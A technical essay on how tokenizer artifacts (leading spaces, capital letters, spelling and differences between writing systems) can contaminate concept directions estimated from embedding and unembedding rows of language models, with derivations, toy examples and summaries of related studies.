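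Some variants are closer than this average, which covers a wide range of tokens. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of multiple-choice tests, compared the embedding rows of answer letters in Llama 3.1. The same letter with and without a leading space had a cosine similarity of about 0.6. Two different letters had a similarity of about 0.3 if neither had a space, and about 0.2 if only one did. The difference between the last two figures suggests that part of each row depends on the space rather than the letter, although the figures come from a handful of tokens.

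Averaging preserves only the part of this distance that all words share, and the 80% figure does not show how large that part is. If the vectors from each word's unspaced token to its spaced token have equal length and an average pairwise cosine of ρ, the shared part has √ρ times that length. With ρ = 0.25, for instance, half the length would be shared, or about 0.56 in the illustration above. Hamilton and Mimno do not report ρ, but anyone with the embedding table could calculate it by subtracting the rows within each pair and averaging the cosines between the resulting vectors.

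Frequency may explain some of the distance. Hamilton and Mimno ran the four tokenizers on 16 gigabytes of text from Dolma, an open training dataset. Tokens with a leading space occurred 2.5 to 2.7 times as often as those without one for Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and 1.66 times as often for Phi. The rows for tokens without a space were therefore probably trained on fewer examples of the word's meaning. However, Dolma is a stand-in for the models' training data. The two variants would also still need different rows if they were equally common.

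### Evidence from unembedding rows

These cosines come from the embedding table, but the log-odds interpretation of concept directions applies to the unembedding table. The best evidence for the unembedding table is visual. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) projected the unembedding rows of Llama 3.1 onto the two directions in which they vary most. In the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions, the rows form two arms, which separate more cleanly as the models grow. Tokens with a leading space are concentrated on one arm and tokens without one on the other. The researchers marked both variants of "a", "red" and "house" in the smallest model, and the two variants of each word are on opposite arms.

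This supports the idea of a shared space component, since the split appears among the largest differences in the table. But the size of that component can't be measured from a two-dimensional projection of three pairs. Liu and colleagues report no cosines between variants and present the finding as preliminary.

The unembedding rows could be further apart than the embedding rows. *Probability Signature* (2025) found that tokens have similar embedding rows when similar tokens follow them, and similar unembedding rows when similar tokens precede them. As whole words, ▁king and king have much the same continuations, but they follow different tokens almost by definition, because the preceding text determines which one the tokenizer uses. So 0.369 is a poor guess for the unembedding table, and the figure there may well be lower.

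Liu and colleagues found a single direction in the unembedding table that approximately encodes the logarithm of each token's frequency. In Llama 3.1 8B, it accounts for about 86% of the variation in log frequency among the tokens they fitted. Two tokens that differ in leading space usually differ in frequency too, so the difference between their rows should include a step along this direction. If ▁king is 2.6 times as common as king, that step should correspond to about ln 2.6, or 0.96, in log frequency.

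### Matched and mixed pairs

The effect on a concept direction depends on whether the two words in each pair have the same spacing. What follows is a derivation. Write the row of a spaced token as

γ(▁w) = γ(w) + s + u_w,

where s is the part of the space difference that all words share and u_w is the part specific to the word w. For a toy example, give each row two coordinates, one for gender and one for spacing. Let king be (−1, 0) and queen be (1, 0), let a leading space add (0, 2), and leave out the word-specific parts.

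| Tokens subtracted | Difference vector | Toy result |
|---|---|---|
| queen − king | γ(queen) − γ(king) | (2, 0) |
| ▁queen − ▁king | γ(queen) − γ(king) + u_queen − u_king | (2, 0) |
| ▁queen − king | γ(queen) − γ(king) + s + u_queen | (2, 2) |

If neither word has a leading space, s does not enter the difference vector. If both have one, s cancels and only the word-specific parts remain. If only "queen" has one, all of s enters the difference vector, and the toy direction is 45 degrees away from gender. Adding more pairs with the same mismatch would not correct this.

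Mismatches in opposite directions offset each other. If 7 of 11 pairs have a leading space only on the second word and the other 4 only on the first, the average contains (7 − 4)/11 = 3/11 of s.

A reasonable-looking rule can easily produce a repeating mismatch. Suppose a researcher looks for the unspaced token first and uses the spaced one only if the word would otherwise be split. Common words would tend to be single tokens without a space, while longer or rarer words would often need one. In a list such as adjective⇒un + adjective, the second word is always the rarer one, so s would enter many pairs with the same sign. Splitting a word can cause a similar mismatch, because only its first piece can carry the leading space.

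In experiments that move the hidden state along a direction containing s, the move would also raise the scores of spaced tokens relative to unspaced ones, whatever their gender. After "became the", spaced tokens already dominate the predictions, so a list of the top five might show nothing unusual. Moving the hidden state the other way would favor unspaced tokens, and a researcher might mistake the resulting word pieces for a failure of the gender direction.

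For unembedding rows, a pair of tokens that both have a leading space is usually better than a pair that both lack one. Tokens with a leading space fit ordinary running text, occur more often in training, and don't also serve as the endings of other words.

Tests of model behavior also favor spaced tokens. *Mind the Gap* scored models' answers to multiple-choice questions using the probabilities of either tokens like A or tokens like ▁A. With the spaced letters, all 15 models scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 13 of them by a statistically significant margin. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 61.5% to 63.9%. In Hamilton and Mimno's main experiment, which restricted models to fixed answer formats, spaced answers also agreed better with human ratings for Llama, Gemma and Qwen, but the space made little difference for Phi. These results show that the variants behave differently as outputs,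 but they don't measure how well either one represents a word's meaning.

### Why a spaced token's probability is not a word's probability

Even a pair of spaced tokens does not give the exact log-odds of two words. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, point out that a leading space marks where a word begins but nothing in the token marks where it ends. Researchers usually calculate a word's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. GPT-2 splits "matron" into ▁mat and ron, so this method gives

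P(matron | x) = P(▁mat | x) · P(ron | x, ▁mat).

This method can never give "matron" a higher probability than "mat", which receives P(▁mat | x), even though "matron" is clearly more plausible after "I was a". The probabilities of all words can also add up to more than 1. In Oh and Schuler's proof, the model assigns a probability of 1 to a first token and then a probability of 1 to a second token that continues the word. The shorter and longer words therefore each receive a probability of 1, for a total of 2.

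Their correction moves the probability of the space from the start of a word to its end:

P(word | x) = P(tokens of the word | x) · P(space next | x, word) / P(space next | x).

Here the probability of "space next" is the total probability of all tokens that begin with a space. In a toy example, the token after "I was a" is certain to begin with a space and has a 0.02 probability of being ▁mat. After ▁mat, the next token has a 0.9 probability of being ron and a 0.05 probability of beginning with a space. After "matron", the probability of a space is 0.9. The usual method gives 0.02 for "mat" and 0.018 for "matron". The corrected figures are 0.001 and about 0.016, which correctly rank "matron" as the more likely word.

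Oh and Schuler developed the correction for research that uses language models to predict how long people take to read each word. The correction made the predictions of Pythia models fit reading times less well. Pimentel and Meister, who proposed the same correction independently, found small improvements on the same data with fully trained models. Oh and Schuler attribute the difference to the statistical methods. The dispute is about human reading and does not affect the argument about probabilities.

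For concept directions, the consequence follows from dividing the corrected probability of "queen" by that of "king". The denominators cancel because the preceding text is the same, which leaves

λ(x)·(γ(▁queen) − γ(▁king)) + log [P(space next | x, ▁queen) / P(space next | x, ▁king)].

The difference vector supplies only the first term. The second term is small if both tokens are about equally likely to end the word. With probabilities of 0.90 and 0.85, it is about 0.06. If one token is ▁mat, with the toy value of 0.05, and the other has 0.90, its magnitude is about 2.9, enough to change the odds by a factor of 18. Punctuation also matters, because a comma after the word makes an immediate space less likely. The single-token filter is therefore necessary for the log-odds interpretation of whole words, but not quite sufficient.

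### Vocabularies with explicit word boundaries

Land and Meister propose a tokenizer that avoids storing whole words twice. Their scheme, inspired by Land's earlier work on reverse-engineering the tokenizer of Anthropic's Claude models, adds a special symbol for a word boundary, written | here. The tokenizer places the symbol on both sides of every word and then deletes any single space between two symbols. "The cat" in lower case goes through these steps:

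```
original text       the cat
add boundaries      |the| |cat|
remove the space    |the||cat|
```

To recover the text, the program replaces each pair of adjacent boundary symbols with a space and deletes the remaining boundary symbols. The vocabulary is built as usual, so a common word can become a single token that includes the symbols at both ends. For example, "the" is the token |the| whether it follows a space, follows a quotation mark or starts a text.

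This eliminates tokens that differ only by a leading space. Word pieces can still have duplicates, since the same letters may have a boundary on the left, the right, both sides or neither. Marking boundaries only on words reduces the average number of characters per token by about 9%, because the spaces next to punctuation and numbers remain. Marking punctuation and numbers too brings the average across six languages to within 1% of an ordinary tokenizer's.

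Land and Meister trained models with 298 million parameters to test whether the change improves prediction. They measured bits per byte, the average amount of information needed to predict each byte of text, where lower is better. With byte-pair encoding and boundaries on words only, bits per byte fell by 0.0085 from 0.8853 in English and by 0.0071 from 0.5503 in Russian, or about 1% in each language. Korean showed no significant change, even though its ordinary vocabulary had the most duplicates, so removing duplicates may not be the reason for the improvement. The new tokens also mark where words end, and the experiments do not separate the effect of this from the effect of removing duplicates.

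Such a vocabulary would remove the choice between ▁king and king when building concept directions, because |king| would be the only whole-word token with that spelling and capitalization. It would also separate words that share their first letters, since the French word "bas" would be |bas|, while "basalt" would begin with a different token, such as |bas without the closing boundary. The probability of |bas| would include the end of the word, so the extra term in the log-odds would disappear for whole-word tokens. A split word would still cause a mismatch, because its first piece has only an opening boundary and its last piece only a closing one.

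Land and Meister did not estimate concept directions, so these advantages are predictions. Their models would make a good test, because the ordinary and modified versions for each language share an architecture and training data. If mixed spacing is an important source of error, choosing tokens carelessly should distort a direction in the ordinary model but not in the modified one, where the same word list should leave no such choice.

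## Capital letters and spelling

Capital letters, like leading spaces, add vocabulary entries for the same word. A tokenizer treats "king", "King" and "KING" as unrelated strings. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) reports 11 entries for "apple" in GPT-4's vocabulary, including "Apple" and "APPLE". Tokens that differ only in capitalization are called case variants.

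Capitalization can have its own direction, or it can unintentionally become part of another concept's direction. The same is true of spelling in general, because a token's row contains information about its letters.

### How capitals change the split

The table below shows how five tokenizers split two words, as reported in *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026). All five store "running" and "Running" as single tokens.

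| Tokenizer | RUNNING | unbelievably | UNBELIEVABLY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | RUNNING | un + bel + iev + ably | UN + BEL + IEV + AB + LY |
| Gemma-3 | RUN + NING | un + bel + iev + ably | UN + BEL + IE + V + AB + LY |
| Llama 3 | RUN + NING | un + belie + vably | UN + BEL + IE + V + AB + LY |
| Qwen2.5 | RUN + NING | un + belie + vably | UN + BEL + IE + V + AB + LY |
| Mistral | R + UN + NING | un + bel + iev + ably | UN + B + EL + I + EV + AB + LY |

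A researcher could therefore use "running" and "RUNNING" as a single-token pair in Gemma-2 but not in the other four. Initial capitals cause less splitting than full capitals. With Qwen2.5's tokenizer, capitalizing the first letter of every word increased the token count by 1.85%, while writing everything in capitals increased it by 7.74%.

Dillitzer and colleagues tested whether capitals change a model's attention, which is the weight each token gets when the model updates its hidden states. They gave 13 models benchmark questions in which they had changed only the letter case, usually using one pattern for the correct answer and another for the surrounding text. In Qwen2.5-7B, writing the answer in capitals raised the average attention to it by about 2.1 percentage points, and alternating capitals ("rUnNiNg") raised it by about 2.8. All seven text models without a reasoning phase responded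 similarly.

More attention did not always improve accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, Llama 3.1 8B went from 29.6% to 44.4% when the correct answer was the only text in capitals. It fell to about 21% with alternating capitals. The gain shows that the model uses capitals as a hint to the right option. The two text-only reasoning models barely responded to the capitals, but both started below 4% on this test, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

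Splitting does not explain the whole effect. In sentences where changing the case left the number of tokens the same, capitals still drew 0.54 points more attention and alternating capitals 2.35 points more. The experiment shows that models treat case variants as different inputs, but because it measures attention, it does not show how much the rows for "king" and "King" differ.

### Is there a single case offset?

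A case direction is useful only if capitalizing a word changes its row in roughly the same way for every word. *UniCase* (2020) built this assumption into a model by making each token's input vector the sum of a vector for the lowercase word and a vector for its capitalization. Capitalizing "king" therefore changes its input vector in exactly the same way as capitalizing "always".

Ordinary models have no such rule, but many seem to learn something close to it. *Vocab Diet* (Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz, 2025) found that adding a fixed vector to the row for "walk" can give a good representation of "Walk" or "walking", in both the embedding and the unembedding table. The paper also reports that the offsets for word forms such as "walking" are less consistent in models with larger vocabularies. Models can also capitalize words by adding a vector while they process text. *Language Models Implement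 Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) traced uppercasing largely to a simple vector that the later computation adds to the hidden state.

*Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Chai and colleagues in which case variants had unrelated representations, which is evidence against a simple offset. The two findings may be compatible, because an offset can be consistent across words and still be a small part of the difference between each word's variants.

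Case variants also differ in use and sometimes in meaning. "King" often starts a sentence, a title or a surname, and "May" and "may" are different words. Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, compared real near duplicates with perfect ones. To create the perfect ones, they gave every token in a 16,000-token vocabulary a copy and chose between the two at random each time the token occurred. The trained model had similar embedding rows for each token and its copy, with an average cosine of about 0.8, but it needed roughly 17% more data than a model without the copies to reach the same performance. Merging real near duplicates such as "now" and "Now" made the model considerably worse, although it should have helped if they were as interchangeable as the perfect ones.

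### The lower⇒upper direction

Park and colleagues estimated a lower⇒upper direction in LLaMA-2 from 34 pairs such as "always" and "Always". Despite the direction's name, this example capitalizes only the first letter. The direction passed the leave-one-out test, so the 34 differences share a component.

They then tested whether capitalization and gender can change separately, using "king", "queen", "King" and "Queen". GPT-4 wrote sentence openings that "king" should complete, such as "Long live the", and the researchers kept 15 for which "king" was LLaMA-2's most likely next word. For each opening, they moved the final hidden state along a concept direction and recorded two log-odds.

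| Direction of the move | "queen" against "king" | "King" against "king" |
|---|---|---|
| male⇒female | rises | nearly unchanged |
| lower⇒upper | nearly unchanged | rises |
| French⇒Spanish | nearly unchanged | nearly unchanged |

The arithmetic behind this test shows how much the 15 openings add. Park and colleagues replaced the hidden state λ(x) with λ(x) + α·Cov(γ)⁻¹g, where g is the concept direction and α sets the size of the move. By the softmax rule, the log-odds of "King" against "king" then change by

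α · gᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ (γ(King) − γ(king)).

This is α times the causal inner product of the concept direction with one difference vector. It does not depend on the text x, so the change is the same for every opening. The flat case odds therefore show that the male⇒female direction is nearly orthogonal to the step from "king" to "King", but repeating the test over 15 openings adds no further evidence for this. The rise of "queen" is weaker evidence if the king–queen pair also helped to form the direction, because part of the rise would then result from how the direction was constructed.

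The predictions after "Long live the" suggest that the separation is slightly imperfect. Before the move, LLaMA-2's four most likely tokens were "king", "King", "Queen" and "queen", in that order. "Queen" still ranked above "queen" at α = 0.1, but below it at 0.2. Their order can change only if the male⇒female direction has some component along the difference between these two tokens. The published list does not mark leading spaces, so the two might differ in spacing as well as case.

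### When a language direction includes capitals

German capitalizes all nouns, so when Park and colleagues pair the French "ami" with the German "Freund" (both "friend"), the pair changes from lower case to a capital as well as from French to German. The German "Arbeit" and Spanish "trabajo" (both "work") change from a capital to lower case. English capitalizes months and French does not, so "April" and "avril" have the same problem, though fewer English words are affected.

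As with leading spaces, the share of pairs with the mismatch determines how much of the case offset stays in the average. Suppose that 20 of the 35 French⇒German pairs are nouns, and that the case offset is perpendicular to the language difference and has the same length. The average then contains 20/35, or 57%, of the case offset. The estimated direction is about 30 degrees away from the language difference, and its cosine with the case direction is about 0.5.

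Park and colleagues found an overlap of this kind. Under the causal inner product, lower⇒upper had a clearly non-zero product with every language direction except French⇒Spanish. They suggest this may be because French and Spanish have similar capitalization rules, while English and German each have their own.

The explanation is plausible. If it is correct, French⇒German should also point partly toward capitals, while German⇒Spanish and English⇒French should point partly away from them. Park and colleagues published only a heat map of absolute values, which doesn't show the signs, but anyone could check the signs by running their code.

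It is less clear whether the overlap is an error. Some connection between the two concepts is correct, because a model that predicts German text should also predict more capitals. Park and colleagues require orthogonality only for concepts that can vary freely, and a German noun in lower case is normally a spelling mistake. But a researcher who uses the direction to detect or produce German would also detect or produce capitals. Estimating the direction only from verbs and adjectives, which are lower case in German, would show how much of the overlap comes from the choice of words.

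Country⇒capital avoids most of this problem. Both words in each of its 15 pairs, such as "Austria" and "Vienna", start with a capital letter, so the shared case offset cancels, just as the offset from a leading space cancels when both words have one. The word-specific part of the case difference remains, but it may be hard to define for names, which rarely appear in lower case.

### Letters in token vectors

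A model receives each token as an index number, not as letters, but its embedding rows still contain a good deal of information about spelling. In an early study of GPT-J, an open model with 4,096 numbers per row, two LessWrong authors who sign as MW and JB trained a linear probe for each letter of the alphabet. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies a row by a learned vector and adds a constant, so the vector is a direction in the embedding table. To guess a token's first letter, they chose the letter whose probe vector had the highest cosine with the token's row. This was right for 98.7% of 46,893 alphabetic tokens, slightly better than the 96.7% GPT-J achieved when asked directly. Other probes could identify tokens with a capital letter, a leading space or the ending "ing".

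These directions also affect GPT-J's output. MW and JB took 100 tokens and added the probe vector for a wrong letter to each token's row, trying three letters per token. GPT-J gave the new letter as the word's first letter in 94% of the trials, and often still defined the word correctly. After they added the vector for "M" to the row for "body", GPT-J still defined the word as the physical structure of a living organism.

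A letter that is easy to read from a row may still be a small part of it. Most rows pointed only slightly toward the probe for their first letter. GPT-J also seems to store the letter in more than one way, because it still answered correctly for about 94.5% of tokens after a row's entire component along the correct probe was removed. An accuracy of 98.7% is therefore weak evidence of how far a letter could turn a concept direction.

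*Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports a similar pattern in newer models. Probes on the embedding rows of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 7B identified the first character more than 80% of the time and were less accurate at each later position. Amber, which has a smaller vocabulary, had little character information in its rows.

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, tested 16 open models from seven families. They put each word into a sentence unrelated to spelling, trained probes on some words and tested them on others. From the probes' accuracy, they subtracted that of a classifier given only the word's length or its unordered set of letters. In all 16 models, the probes identified the first and last letters more accurately than this baseline. About 70% of the advantage for the last letter, and a little over half for the first,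 was already present in the embedding row, before any layer had processed the text.

At least three of these models, the smaller Qwen3 versions, have tied tables, so their unembedding rows carry the same letter information.

Token length is a possible confound in such studies. A ten-letter token is much more likely to contain an "e" than a three-letter one, so a probe that detects length can appear to detect letters. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) controls for this by matching the lengths of tokens with and without the letter. Concept directions need a similar check, because "actress" is longer than "actor" and "unable" is longer than "able".

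### How a shared ending enters a direction

The model design proposed by Rabe and colleagues makes the effect of spelling easy to follow, because it adds the letters to each token's input vector explicitly. The vector for a token t is

½ · [e(t) + (b₁ + b₂ + … + b₁₆) / z].

Here e(t) is an ordinary learned row, b₁ to b₁₆ are learned vectors for the token's first 16 bytes, and z is a constant that keeps the two parts about equally large. Shorter tokens are padded with a null byte, written ∅ below. The full design also rotates each byte vector according to its position, but leaving out the rotation barely changed the test loss (2.899 instead of 2.897, where lower is better).

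The following derivation uses the simpler version and assumes that each word is one token. In the sum of byte vectors, all shared letters cancel:

```
actress  − actor     e + 2s − o − 2∅
waitress − waiter        2s     − 2∅
hostess  − host      e + 2s     − 3∅
princess − prince        2s     − 2∅
```

The average of the four is 2s + 0.5e − 0.25o − 2.25∅. The double "s" keeps its full size because it appears in every pair, and the negative null term means the direction also points toward longer tokens. A male⇒female direction built from this list would score "glass" and "boss" as somewhat female. Adding pairs such as "king" and "queen" weakens this effect.

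A shared first letter works the same way. Every pair in adjective⇒un + adjective adds "u" and "n", so the direction partly encodes "starts with un" as well as negation. In pairs such as "king" and "queen", the first letters also change, but differently from pair to pair, so their contributions shrink as more pairs are added. For capitalization, the spelling part of "King" minus "king" is K − k, while that of "Always" minus "always" is A − a. These share a component only if training gives the byte vectors a common difference between capital and lowercase letters.

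Rabe and colleagues trained models with up to about 800 million parameters this way and found that the method reached the same performance with about 8% less computing. The largest model's accuracy at counting letters rose from 12.6% to 27.4%. However, most of the general improvement may have little to do with spelling. The design lowered the test loss from 2.912 to 2.897. Giving each token the spelling of a random other token lowered it to 2.901, which is about three-quarters of the gain.

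An ordinary model has to learn any such letter components during training, so the derivation shows how they could enter a direction but not how large they are. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) provides evidence that meaning and written form are mixed in LLaMA-2. The researchers transformed hidden states with the weights of attention heads that copy word meanings. Analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing were then correct 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the raw hidden states. They also built a transformation from heads that copy literal tokens, which produced analogies such as coding − code + dance = dancing.

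With a suffix like "ing", spelling and grammar almost always occur together, so regular pairs alone cannot show whether a direction measures spelling or grammar, but exceptions can. "Spring" and "string" end in "ing" without being forms of a verb, so a verb⇒-ing direction should not score them higher than comparable nouns such as "summer" and "rope" if it measures grammar. Irregular forms allow the opposite check. A past-tense direction estimated from pairs like "accept" and "accepted" should still fit "go" and "went" if it represents tense rather than the letters "ed".

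## Differences between scripts

A script is a writing system, such as the Latin alphabet, Cyrillic or Chinese characters. English, French, German and Spanish, the languages in Park and colleagues' LLaMA-2 experiments, all use the Latin alphabet. If a researcher pairs English words with Russian or Chinese ones, the words in each pair differ in script as well as language, and often in number of tokens. A language direction built from these pairs will include those differences.

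### How tokenizers treat different scripts

Byte-pair encoding creates tokens for frequent strings, so a script that is common in the tokenizer's training text gets tokens for whole words. A rarer script may get tokens only for single characters, or none at all. UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, adds to this inequality because it uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter, two for a Cyrillic letter, and three for a Chinese character or a letter of Devanagari, the script of Hindi. A tokenizer that starts from bytes needs two merges to build a Hindi letter, while an unaccented Latin letter is a token from the start.

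Tokenizers also differ in how they handle a character that has no token. Of the 14 tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues compared, 12 can encode such a character as bytes. One of the other two, the tokenizer of Google's early multilingual model mBERT, replaces it with a general "unknown" token. All unknown characters then have the same row, so the difference between any two of their rows is zero.

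Chinese, Japanese and Thai are written without spaces between words. A tokenizer that splits text at spaces before merging therefore leaves a run of Chinese characters in one piece. Merges can then cross word boundaries, so a token can be longer than a word as well as shorter. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) gives an example from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, whose vocabulary stores 植物百科通 as one token containing the words for "plant" and "encyclopedia".

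### Tokens per word

For *EXECUTE*, Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2025) translated simple English stories into other languages and counted tokens with the tokenizers of Aya Expanse, Gemma 2, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. The last column below gives their averages across the five. The byte counts for the word "water" are calculated from its UTF-8 encoding. They equal the word's token counts in ByT5, a Google model that uses single bytes as tokens.

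| Language | "Water" | Bytes (ByT5 tokens) | Average tokens per word, five tokenizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | water | 5 | 1.32 |
| Russian | вода | 8 | 2.36 |
| Chinese | 水 | 3 | 1.25 |
| Hindi | पानी | 12 | 2.80 |

Chinese does well because its words are short, at about 1.5 characters each. Edman and colleagues had to use segmentation software to find the words, so the Chinese figure partly depends on where that software draws the boundaries. A Hindi token covers only 1.3 characters on average, counting a letter and its vowel signs as one character, while an English token covers about three letters.

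These averages hide large differences between tokenizers. Altıntaş and colleagues found that GPT-2 uses 1.30 tokens per English word and 3.54 per Chinese word. The figures are 1.26 and 1.49 for Llama 3.2, and 1.28 and 1.21 for Qwen3, which therefore splits Chinese words slightly less than English ones.

The single-token filter can remove a large share of translation pairs. In running text, Llama 3.2 splits 20% of English words and 35% of Chinese words into multiple tokens. If these splits were independent, 52% of English–Chinese pairs would pass the filter. For Qwen3, which splits 21% and 16%, the figure would be 66%. A list of distinct words would probably lose more pairs, because running text consists mostly of common words, which tokenizers split less often.

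### What a cross-script pair adds to a difference vector

The difference between the rows for ▁water and 水 contains the change from English to Chinese and a script offset, the part of the change from Latin letters to Chinese characters that repeats across words. As with leading spaces, the softmax rule gives a reason to expect this offset in the unembedding table, because in the middle of a Chinese sentence a model has to score thousands of Chinese tokens above thousands of Latin ones.

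The pair also differs in spacing. The usual English token begins with a space and the Chinese one does not, so the space offset enters every pair with the same sign. Using the token "water" without a leading space avoids this, though that token is less suitable. Russian and Hindi put spaces between words, so a researcher can match the spacing if both words, with their leading spaces, are single tokens.

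LLaMA-2's tokenizer adds a space to the start of every string. Its vocabulary has no token for 水 with a leading space, so it returns a separate space token followed by 水. Code that takes the first token of each word would use the space token's row for 水 and any other Chinese word that is split this way. Altıntaş and colleagues found that Phi-3's tokenizer, which follows SentencePiece, needs more than one token for 97% of Chinese words, and added spaces may be part of the reason.

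Finally, the two words may have different numbers of tokens. If the English word is a single token and the researcher represents a split Hindi word by its first token, the difference between their vectors also includes a change from a whole word to a piece of one. Like the space mismatch, this change would have the same sign in most pairs.

Suppose, as a toy example, that the script offset and the space offset are each as long as the language difference, and that all three are perpendicular to each other. The estimated direction is then about 55 degrees away from the language difference. Matching the spacing removes the space offset, but the estimated direction is still 45 degrees away.

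For concepts other than language, choosing both words of each pair from the same script avoids the problem. Neither the Russian pair король and королева ("king" and "queen") nor its English equivalent contains a script offset. A gender direction can therefore combine pairs from several scripts, as long as each pair uses only one.

### Why translation pairs cannot separate script from language

The following derivation assumes that a token's row is a sum of three parts, one each for the meaning, the language and the script. Averaging many English–Russian translation pairs cancels the meaning and leaves

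(Russian − English) + (Cyrillic − Latin).

Moving any vector from the first bracket to the second leaves the sum unchanged, so the pairs cannot determine either bracket. More pairs only make the estimate of the sum more precise. More languages do not help either if each has a single script. Adding Bulgarian and French would show how languages differ within each script, but a component that separates Russian and Bulgarian from English and French could come from Cyrillic or from both being Slavic languages.

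In *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Valois, Souza and colleagues used a gender concept to steer the text of Llama 3.1 70B in the eight languages the model supports. Hindi and Thai responded much more strongly than the others. They are the only two of the eight that are non-European and the only two that don't use the Latin alphabet, so the result can't show which of these differences matters.

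Two kinds of comparison can separate the effect of language from the effect of script. One uses words from different languages that share a script, such as "good" and "bueno", which Valois and colleagues use to illustrate an English⇒Spanish direction. The other uses the same words written in two scripts. Serbian suits this second comparison because its speakers use both Latin and Cyrillic, and the letters map nearly exactly between the two.

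| Pair | Language | Script | Left after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| good, bueno | English⇒Spanish | Latin | language |
| voda, вода | Serbian | Latin⇒Cyrillic | script |
| water, вода | English⇒Russian | Latin⇒Cyrillic | language and script |

If the script offset is the same for all languages, subtracting the Serbian average from the English⇒Russian average leaves the language difference. The same method could work for Devanagari, using transliterated Hindi such as "pani" for पानी.

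Serbian words can, however, share their token rows with other languages. The string вода means "water" in both Russian and Serbian, so the two languages share one token and its row. Most of that row's training probably came from Russian, which is far more common online. The Latin "voda" is also a Czech, Slovak and Slovenian word. The Serbian pair therefore compares a group of languages that use Cyrillic with a group that uses Latin letters, so the difference between the rows partly reflects language as well as script.

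Simplified and traditional Chinese may offer a better comparison for token rows. The two forms of "country", 国 and 國, are each one character, and neither needs a space. A researcher could keep only the pairs in which both characters are single tokens. However, the offset would cover only two closely related scripts and would include any differences between the regions that use them.

### Early measurements of script in token vectors

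Two studies of older multilingual models showed that script can be prominent in token embeddings, but how prominent depends on the model. In *Hyperpolyglot LLMs*, Wen-Yi and Mimno (2023) examined the token embeddings of XLM-R (3.5 billion parameters) and mT5 (3.7 billion). They labeled each token by its main writing system, or as punctuation, a number or a symbol. They then trained linear classifiers to recognize each category from the embeddings, using balanced data so that guessing would be right half the time. Average accuracy was 99.2% for XLM-R and 93.3% for mT5.

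The two models differed much more when Wen-Yi and Mimno listed the 50 nearest neighbors of individual tokens. In XLM-R, the neighbors covered an average of 1.64 script categories and were mostly related words in the same language. In mT5, they covered an average of 7.61 and were often translations. For example, the neighbors of "Nike" included "Sony", "BMW" and "Toyota" in XLM-R, and the brand's name in Japanese, Arabic and Korean in mT5. Neither model was explicitly trained to translate, and the study does not establish why they differ.

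A classifier can separate scripts accurately even when the offset between them is small. Suppose that translations differ only by a script offset perpendicular to all differences in meaning, and that unrelated words in the same script are 1.4 units apart. A linear classifier can separate the scripts perfectly whether the offset is 0.5 or 2 units long, but a word is closer to its translation than to an unrelated word in its own script only when the offset is 0.5. The neighbor counts are therefore a better guide than the accuracies to how much a script offset could distort a direction, and they suggest a larger distortion in XLM-R than in mT5.

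Script can also depend on the type of word. Japanese uses katakana mainly for words of foreign origin and hiragana for native ones. In mT5, katakana tokens had more varied neighbors, most often in Latin script, while hiragana tokens were mostly near other hiragana tokens. Comparing the two scripts would therefore also compare different kinds of words, even though the language is the same.

In *Tomato, Tomato, Tomate*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024) asked how much multilingual models need a separate embedding row for each token. They grouped mBERT's tokens by cosine similarity and gave each group one shared row, the average of its members' rows. With 5% as many rows as the original vocabulary and some further training, the model kept more than 90% of its performance on four classification tasks. Passage retrieval was more sensitive to the grouping, but the model kept over 85% of its performance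 there with 20% as many rows. Using a smaller vocabulary with the same number of rows did much worse, so the groups had preserved useful shared information.

Some groups mixed scripts, such as one containing "they" and the Korean 그들은, which has the same meaning. But Zhang and colleagues had first trained the rows behind these published examples to match bilingual dictionaries, so the examples are weak evidence that ordinary training groups translations together. Written form also influenced the groups. The group for the pronoun "I" consisted mainly of single letters such as "A" and "B". The study covers only encoder models, which read text without generating it, so it provides no evidence about unembedding rows in models that generate text.

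### Measurements on current vocabularies

Miyashita analyzed the unembedding tables of three newer models with singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions that account for most of a table's size. For each of the top 30 directions, he took the 20 highest-scoring tokens and calculated the average cosine between their rows. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Korean characters dominated several of the most coherent directions, with average cosines of 0.62 to 0.66. These tokens shared a script but not a meaning. Two of the leading directions in GPT-OSS-120B corresponded to simplified and traditional Chinese characters.

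Script is therefore one of the larger differences between rows in at least two current vocabularies. The lack of shared meaning in the Korean groups is less informative, because most of these tokens are probably syllables with little meaning of their own. According to Edman and colleagues, a Korean token covers only about 1.25 characters on average, and a Korean word has more than three. Gemma-2-2B also had a direction that crossed scripts, with names and places in Hebrew, Ukrainian, Spanish and Greek.

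In *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, Kim and Lee (2025) trained linear probes on hidden states to recognize five languages, which gave one direction per language. They assigned each unembedding row to the direction with the highest cosine similarity, then measured what share of the tokens assigned to each language actually belonged to it. For Chinese, the share was 17.7% in Qwen2.5-7B and 4.1% in Llama 3.1 8B. For Spanish, French and German, it did not exceed 2% in any of the six models.

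Kim and Lee's measurements are too indirect to support their conclusion that models distinguish languages by structures learned in training rather than by surface features such as script. They identified Spanish, French and German tokens by their accented characters, so a Spanish word like "bueno" would not count. For Chinese, assigning tokens at random would give a match equal to the share of Chinese tokens in the vocabulary, which is larger in Qwen2.5 than in Llama 3.1. Without a comparison to that baseline, the higher figure for Qwen2.5 could reflect its tokenizer alone.

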